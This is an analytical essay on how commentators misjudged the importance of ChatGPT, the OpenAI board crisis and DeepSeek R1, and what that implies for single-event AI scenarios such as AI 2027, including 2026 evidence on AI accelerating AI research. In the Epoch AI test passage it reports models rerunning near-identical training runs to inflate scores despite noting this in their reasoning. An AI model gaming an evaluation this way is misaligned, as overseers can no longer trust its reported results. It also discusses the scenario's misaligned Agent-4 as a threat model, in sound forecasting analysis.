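OpenAI's staff knew more about ChatGPT than anyone else, but they badly underestimated its appeal. It reached a million users in five days. In an internal poll, most staff guessed that it would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of a million as wildly optimistic, according to techyes. An Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Some employees, including people who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. The day before the launch, Greg Brockman predicted "No more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times report relayed by Business Insider.

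OpenAI's staff were confident in the technology, but their inside knowledge made them worse at predicting how much the public would like ChatGPT. In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it had been obvious that GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained, would change the world. He saw ChatGPT as a way to get the company's servers and software ready for GPT-4. He wrongly thought that nobody would want GPT-3.5, because once the staff had a better model they saw only flaws in the old one. OpenAI had also been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT, so the staff had little sign that millions would use it by choice.

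Some caution is needed because most of these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, and a modest launch that surprised everyone makes a good story for the company. The leadership also took the release seriously. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* recounts that executives spent an entire meeting on whether to go ahead. But several accounts agree on how much OpenAI underestimated the response. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything" (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*).

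OpenAI's board had no chance to forecast ChatGPT's reception. Helen Toner told a podcast that the directors learned of the release on Twitter (Fortune (2024)), and she later testified that they found out through social media (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026)). Toner gives this as an example of Altman withholding information. Low expectations could explain it instead or as well, since executives might not think to warn a board about a research preview that they expected to attract 50,000 people.

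After the launch, some people instead overstated ChatGPT's growth by claiming it set an outright record. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?* finds that the mobile game Pokémon GO grew faster. However, Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release, while AI Impacts found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before it came out.

### A week's delay over R1

R1's importance was easier to see, but most people noticed it a week late. In *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez tracked posts that mentioned DeepSeek in 17 Bluesky communities. After the release on 20 January 2025, posts rose slightly in the AI research, general AI, computer science and engineering communities. Communities further from the subject stayed largely quiet until 27 January, the day the market fell. In 10 of the 11 communities with enough data to analyse, activity peaked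 within two days of that date.

| Community | Members who posted about DeepSeek, January–February 2025 | Rate of spontaneous posting on 27 January, relative to a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 21.1% | 52 times |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times |

The last column measures how readily people began to post about DeepSeek when nobody they followed was posting about it. AI researchers had the smallest increase of the 11 groups, probably because DeepSeek was already a normal subject for them. It was almost entirely new to sociologists.

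Huynh and colleagues took the date of 27 January from app rankings, share prices and press coverage rather than picking the day when posts peaked. But a search for "DeepSeek" cannot separate interest in R1 from interest in Nvidia's losses, and some of the people who seemed to discover R1 that Monday were discussing the stock market.

Anyone could download R1 from the first day, so lack of information does not explain the delay. Non-specialists seem to have needed a sign they could interpret, such as a Chinese app at the top of Apple's chart or a record loss on Wall Street. Their attention also faded quickly. Posts about DeepSeek fell to a low level and stayed there until the data end in August 2026, even though Chinese open-weight models kept spreading. Posts about Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, rose in early 2026, before either of the Claude-related events that Huynh and colleagues tracked,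 and remained high.

### Verdicts that went too far

WIRED's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (November 2023) said that the AI industry "may have been profoundly changed" by the five-day board crisis at OpenAI. Its predictions were firmer. It reported that analysts expected OpenAI to move closer to Microsoft, but Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board within eight months and later its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The article also said that AI companies now looked more like ordinary profit-seeking businesses, but OpenAI had turned towards commerce years before.

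During the board crisis, a rumour spread that OpenAI had built AGI and that the board, on Ilya Sutskever's advice, had stepped in to stop it. The directors' later testimony, however, was about whether they could trust Altman. People who had heard many stories about a decisive moment in AI had interpreted a management dispute as such a moment.

Later judgments can be wrong too. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that insiders now call the crisis the "Blip". Brockman now attributes it to interpersonal tensions that OpenAI's leaders had failed to deal with. But the change of board lasted, and people at OpenAI have reasons to play the crisis down, since Altman still runs the company.

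Many commentators saw correctly that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had come close to the American leaders with R1 at a much lower price, but they wrongly inferred that the industry would need fewer chips. Spending on chips went on to rise steeply. On 27 January 2025 an AFP story in Fortune, *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies*, quoted the market analyst David Morrison as saying that investors had to reconsider the outlook for capital spending. Yet Meta's shares rose that day, perhaps because some investors saw that a large buyer of chips could benefit from cheaper AI.

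### What the better judges relied on

Soon after the market fell, Yasir Atalan of CSIS wrote that R1 was not a Sputnik moment. He cited the Jevons paradox to predict that demand for powerful chips would keep growing, which it did, though not necessarily for that reason. He also thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated the release of R1 and three other models, but his only evidence was their timing. He added that the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment, which made his verdict on R1 harder to prove wrong.

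The philosopher Toby Ord's view of the OpenAI board crisis has held up well. He told WIRED that OpenAI had been on a "collision course" for a long time, and that if the nonprofit board had no real power, it was probably good that the crisis had exposed this.

Kahn compared ChatGPT with Netscape Navigator, the 1994 web browser that introduced most people to an internet that already existed. Writing eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, he said only that the comparison "might turn out" to be right. It was accurate in that ChatGPT changed the public's use of AI, not the underlying technology. Kahn also warned that OpenAI might lose its lead, as Netscape had.

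Each of them looked beyond the event to something that changes more slowly: the supply of chips, the distribution of power inside a company, or the way earlier inventions had reached the public. That seems a sensible method, but three successes chosen in hindsight can't prove that it works, because so many people comment on every major AI event that some will be right by luck.

Denying that an event is decisive is also an easy way to be right. Someone who dismissed every diplomatic cable from 1979 as unimportant would have been correct 99.95% of the time, but would have missed all 168 that historians chose. Atalan therefore deserves more credit for his forecast about chips, which could easily have been wrong, than for rejecting the Sputnik comparison.

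### Characters who know that the moment is decisive

The committee in *AI 2027* knows in October 2027 that it faces a momentous choice. This is fairly plausible, because its members have seen the evidence against Agent-4 and the decision is theirs. They can judge the importance of that moment much better than someone reading about R1 in a newspaper could judge the importance of R1.

However, it is easier to know that a decision is important than to know what depends on it. OpenAI's directors understood that firing Altman was serious, but they misjudged how employees would react. Danto's argument also applies to the fictional committee. Its choice proves decisive because Agent-4 is misaligned and because, in the slowdown ending, researchers build a safer replacement. The members can't be sure of either when they decide.

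The committee's members would also have to recognise the danger quickly. OpenBrain's research is so fast by then that even a week's delay, like the delay in reacting to R1, would be very damaging. But a committee that reacted to every warning would face many false alarms. If warnings about AI were as unreliable as the diplomats' labels, the committee would meet about 45 times for each real emergency and still miss nine emergencies out of ten. Nobody knows the true rates for AI, but a realistic committee would probably have sat through several false alarms, and its members would be more inclined to doubt the next warning.

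*AI 2027* also includes a turning point that its characters do not recognise, the adoption of neuralese seven months earlier. This is closer to what happened with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released partly to prepare for something it considered more important.

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was the arrival of AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He also recalled feeling, in the first week after GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, that the technology would transform the world over the following years. If his memory is accurate, a few people at OpenAI recognised GPT-4's importance about seven months before the public could use it, but badly misjudged ChatGPT, which they were about to release.

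## How far these cases count against scenarios built on one event

A critic of single-event plots could use ChatGPT, the OpenAI board crisis and R1 to argue as follows:

1. Commentators hailed three events in AI as decisive, but the consequences were mostly diffuse.
2. Future events in AI will resemble those three.
3. Therefore, a scenario in which one event settles the outcome will mislead its readers.

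The first premise is broadly right, with exceptions such as the new OpenAI board and the rush of rival chatbots after ChatGPT. The effects on jobs, laws and the supply of open-weight models took years and had many other causes. The argument therefore depends on how much three cases can show and on whether future events will work the same way.

### How little three cases can show

Suppose that none of the three events was decisive, and that every hailed event has the same independent chance $p$ of being decisive. The chance of seeing no decisive event in three is $(1-p)^3$. By the usual 5% standard, we can rule out a value of $p$ only if it makes that result less than 5% likely. The highest value we can't rule out is

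$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - \sqrt[3]{0.05} = 1 - 0.368 \approx 0.63$$

Even if 63% of hailed events were decisive, a sample of three would include no decisive event about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 10% or more by the same standard would take 29 hailed events, none of them decisive.

Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives a best guess instead of a limit. If $s$ of $n$ past events were decisive, the chance that the next one will be is

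$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{0+1}{3+2} = 20\%$$

By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one decisive event among the next three is 43%. But this figure depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption that every value of $p$ was equally likely before we saw any evidence, which amounts to even odds that the first event is decisive. Those odds are too high if most claims of a turning point are wrong. Someone who started at 2%, based on one decisive event in 50, would move only to 1.9% after seeing three more ordinary events.

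The estimate also depends on what counts as decisive. The board crisis decided who could restrain Altman, but it probably didn't decide the course of AI. Counting it as decisive raises the estimate from Laplace's rule to 40% and the upper limit to 86%.

These sums also overstate the evidence by treating the three events as independent, when the board crisis and R1 both happened during the boom that ChatGPT started. The events were chosen for their fame, not at random. If decisive events usually become famous, finding none among three famous ones is slightly stronger evidence than the sums suggest. But a list of famous events will miss the decisive moment if it is often a private one, like OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3.

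Two of the three were also product releases, which have little in common with the choice in *AI 2027*, where a committee decides whether to keep using a dangerous AI system. Only the board crisis resembles that choice, and with one relevant case, the upper limit is 95%.

### Slow institutions and fast research

ChatGPT, the board crisis and R1 affected the world mainly through customers, investors, employees and legislatures. Most of these groups take time to respond, so the effects were diffuse. *AI 2027* instead relies on a company using its AI to build better AI. The company can build its next model without waiting for customers to buy anything or legislatures to vote.

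The past cases are still relevant to such a plot, because institutions could stay as slow as they were while research speeds up, and then more would happen before anyone outside the company could respond. The table lists four responses to ChatGPT and shows how much ordinary progress in AI methods would fit into each delay at three research speeds. *AI 2027* has research running 10 times as fast in June 2027 and about 50 times as fast in September.

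| Response to ChatGPT | Delay | Years of progress at 2 times | At 10 times | At 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google announces Bard | 10 weeks | 0.4 | 1.9 | 9.6 |
| China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 19 weeks | 0.7 | 3.7 | 18 |
| European Parliament votes for rules on foundation models | 28 weeks | 1.1 | 5.4 | 27 |
| Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit | 48 weeks | 1.8 | 9.2 | 46 |

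If AI research runs at twice its ordinary speed, the delays are tolerable, but at 50 times, nearly everything depends on the people already in a position to act when the event happens. The delays that spread out the effects of past events could therefore make a future event more decisive. Whether they do depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Evidence from 2026 on AI speeding up AI research

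The strongest evidence of a large speed-up comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

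When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though most of the evidence for this is not public.

A doubling in the overall pace implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to make up the whole difference. With $M$ as the speed-up in overall progress and $\sigma$ as the share of ordinary progress that comes from better methods, the speed-up in methods is

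$$m = 1 + \frac{M-1}{\sigma}$$

Cotra puts $m$ at about 2.5 to 3 when $M$ is 2 (a $\sigma$ of two-thirds to a half), then widens the range to 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power is fixed, researchers have to work $m^2$ times as fast, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

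In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which they place five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect that 2027 will bring AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

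AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. As recently as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of the model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A surprise that large should change a forecast, but METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change, so the new forecast has the same weaknesses. If the true overall speed-up were 1.4-fold and AI accounted for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale,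 the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3-fold.

Epoch AI's October test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), is the main evidence on the other side. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. The benchmark was a method people had recently invented, which has a model learn from its own mistakes and which neither model had seen. The models had no internet access and had to come up with ideas, run experiments and interpret the results by themselves.

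Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although they wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but they also failed to match it. This suggests that these models still have difficulty carrying out research ideas, as well as coming up with them.

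An earlier test had a similar result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected the results.

These tests and METR's findings are compatible. The tests measured whether AI could do a whole research project alone, while METR studied a company where people choose the projects and AI does much of the work. A tool can make people ten times as fast at most of their tasks without being able to replace them. The tests also covered only one training method and two papers, and they used publicly available models, while Anthropic's staff use newer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

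In Cotra's calculations, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, because computing power limits research. Inference Magazine's reviewer made this objection to *AI 2027* in 2025, calculating that OpenBrain would have only about 25 chips for experiments per AI programmer in March 2027 and arguing that the number of experiments it could run would be the main limit on progress. The reviewer expected AI programmers better than any human to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, not 5 times as *AI 2027* assumes. On Cotra's estimate, Anthropic is already in the upper part of that range while still relying on human researchers, so the reviewer was probably too cautious. Mowshowitz also notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but a speed-up of 2 or 3 times is still far from 50.

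The mechanism in *AI 2027* is therefore real, and its early stages have happened roughly on the story's schedule. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may be another sign of this mechanism. The later stages require AI that can do research without people, and the public evidence for that is much weaker. The premise that future events will resemble past ones was reasonable when ChatGPT came out but is now doubtful for events inside AI companies.

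### What the scenarios are for

The argument also assumes that a single-event plot is a prediction, which is true of only some scenarios. *AI 2027* states its aim as "predictive accuracy", and its creators have since publicly graded its predictions. They also describe it as one of many possible futures and not as a recommendation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he saw about a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that fast. In a reply to readers on its blog, the AI Futures Project ranked being correct as its first priority and explaining its ideas clearly and engagingly to a wide audience as its second.

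CFG instead wants its scenarios, which it calls "not predictive", to draw policymakers' attention to plausible paths and important decisions. It chose them partly for their relevance to policy. For example, it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it thought policymakers would learn more from futures with misuse, although it didn't think the omitted futures unlikely. So the number of disasters in CFG's scenarios doesn't show how often it expects disasters.

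CFG's Arms race scenario uses an event to highlight a choice. In the first version, the rivalry between two countries led to open conflict. Outside experts suggested that the countries might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. Because a single decision separates the two endings, readers can compare them regardless of how likely each one is.

An event can also make a long process easier to follow. A real company would probably decide how far to trust a system like Agent-4 in dozens of small steps, such as giving it more computing power or cancelling an inspection. *AI 2027* puts most of this into one committee meeting, which shows readers that the people in charge have to act on ambiguous evidence. But readers may then watch for a dramatic meeting and miss the small steps.

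One way to tell whether an event is only a storytelling device is to replace it with ten smaller decisions spread over a year and see whether the story ends the same way. The race ending of *AI 2027* would stay the same, because ten small decisions to keep using Agent-4 would have the same result as one large one. The slowdown ending would change, because if OpenBrain slowed down bit by bit over a year, Agent-4 would have time to react and DeepCent, two months behind, would have time to overtake. Evidence about single events therefore matters more for the slowdown ending, which depends on one.

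### Rare events and correctable assumptions

A defender of single-event plots has another good reply: decisive events may be very rare and still matter more than everything else. Suppose that one hailed event in a hundred is decisive, and that it matters a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. Decisive events would then account for

$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 91\%$$

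of the total effect. Yet a random sample of three events would contain no decisive one 97% of the time. Three ordinary cases are what we should expect to see in such a world, so they can't rule it out.

This reply can be used to defend every scenario built on one event, including careless ones, so it is no reason to believe any of them. The cases are more useful for checking a scenario's assumptions about people and institutions, which can be wrong even if the central event is possible.

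The speed of response is the easiest to check. In *AI 2027*, a committee forms, considers the evidence and votes within about a month. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that no one has ever seen the White House spot a problem, make a plan, gather ten people and hold a vote that quickly. The real cases mostly support the objection, but they also suggest that existing bodies can act quickly. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman in a day because it already existed and needed only four votes. The US government restricted the H20 by writing to one company. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had to be created, was set up eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. A scenario that needs a quick decision should therefore give it to a body that already has the power to act. *AI 2027* would be more believable if its committee had been meeting since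 the spring.

Scenarios also tend to make the danger too easy to recognise. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo about Agent-4 quickly brings in the government. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* expects many serious people to dismiss such a newspaper report as exaggerated. It is also sceptical of plots in which a country suddenly "wakes up", noting that even ChatGPT persuaded most people only that AI was probably important. The week-long delay over R1 and the diplomats' many false alarms also suggest that the importance of an event is hard to judge at the time.

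Scenarios built on one event most need correcting in how much power they give a single actor. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog observed that every concrete scenario contains unstated assumptions about who may decide, who can overrule them and who will comply without being forced. OpenAI's board could not make its staff comply, and Anthropic's leaders had no power over their rivals. In its commentary, MIRI also expects no clear front-runner in 2027, with competitors less than two months behind.

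These failures all involve attempts to restrain someone, which requires other people's cooperation, whereas a decision to carry on does not. If OpenBrain's committee votes to keep using Agent-4, it doesn't have to persuade any employee to stay, and no rival has to stop. The cases are therefore stronger evidence against stories in which one good decision saves everyone than against stories in which one bad decision is fatal. But even a bad decision makes little difference if a competitor two months behind would have made the same one.
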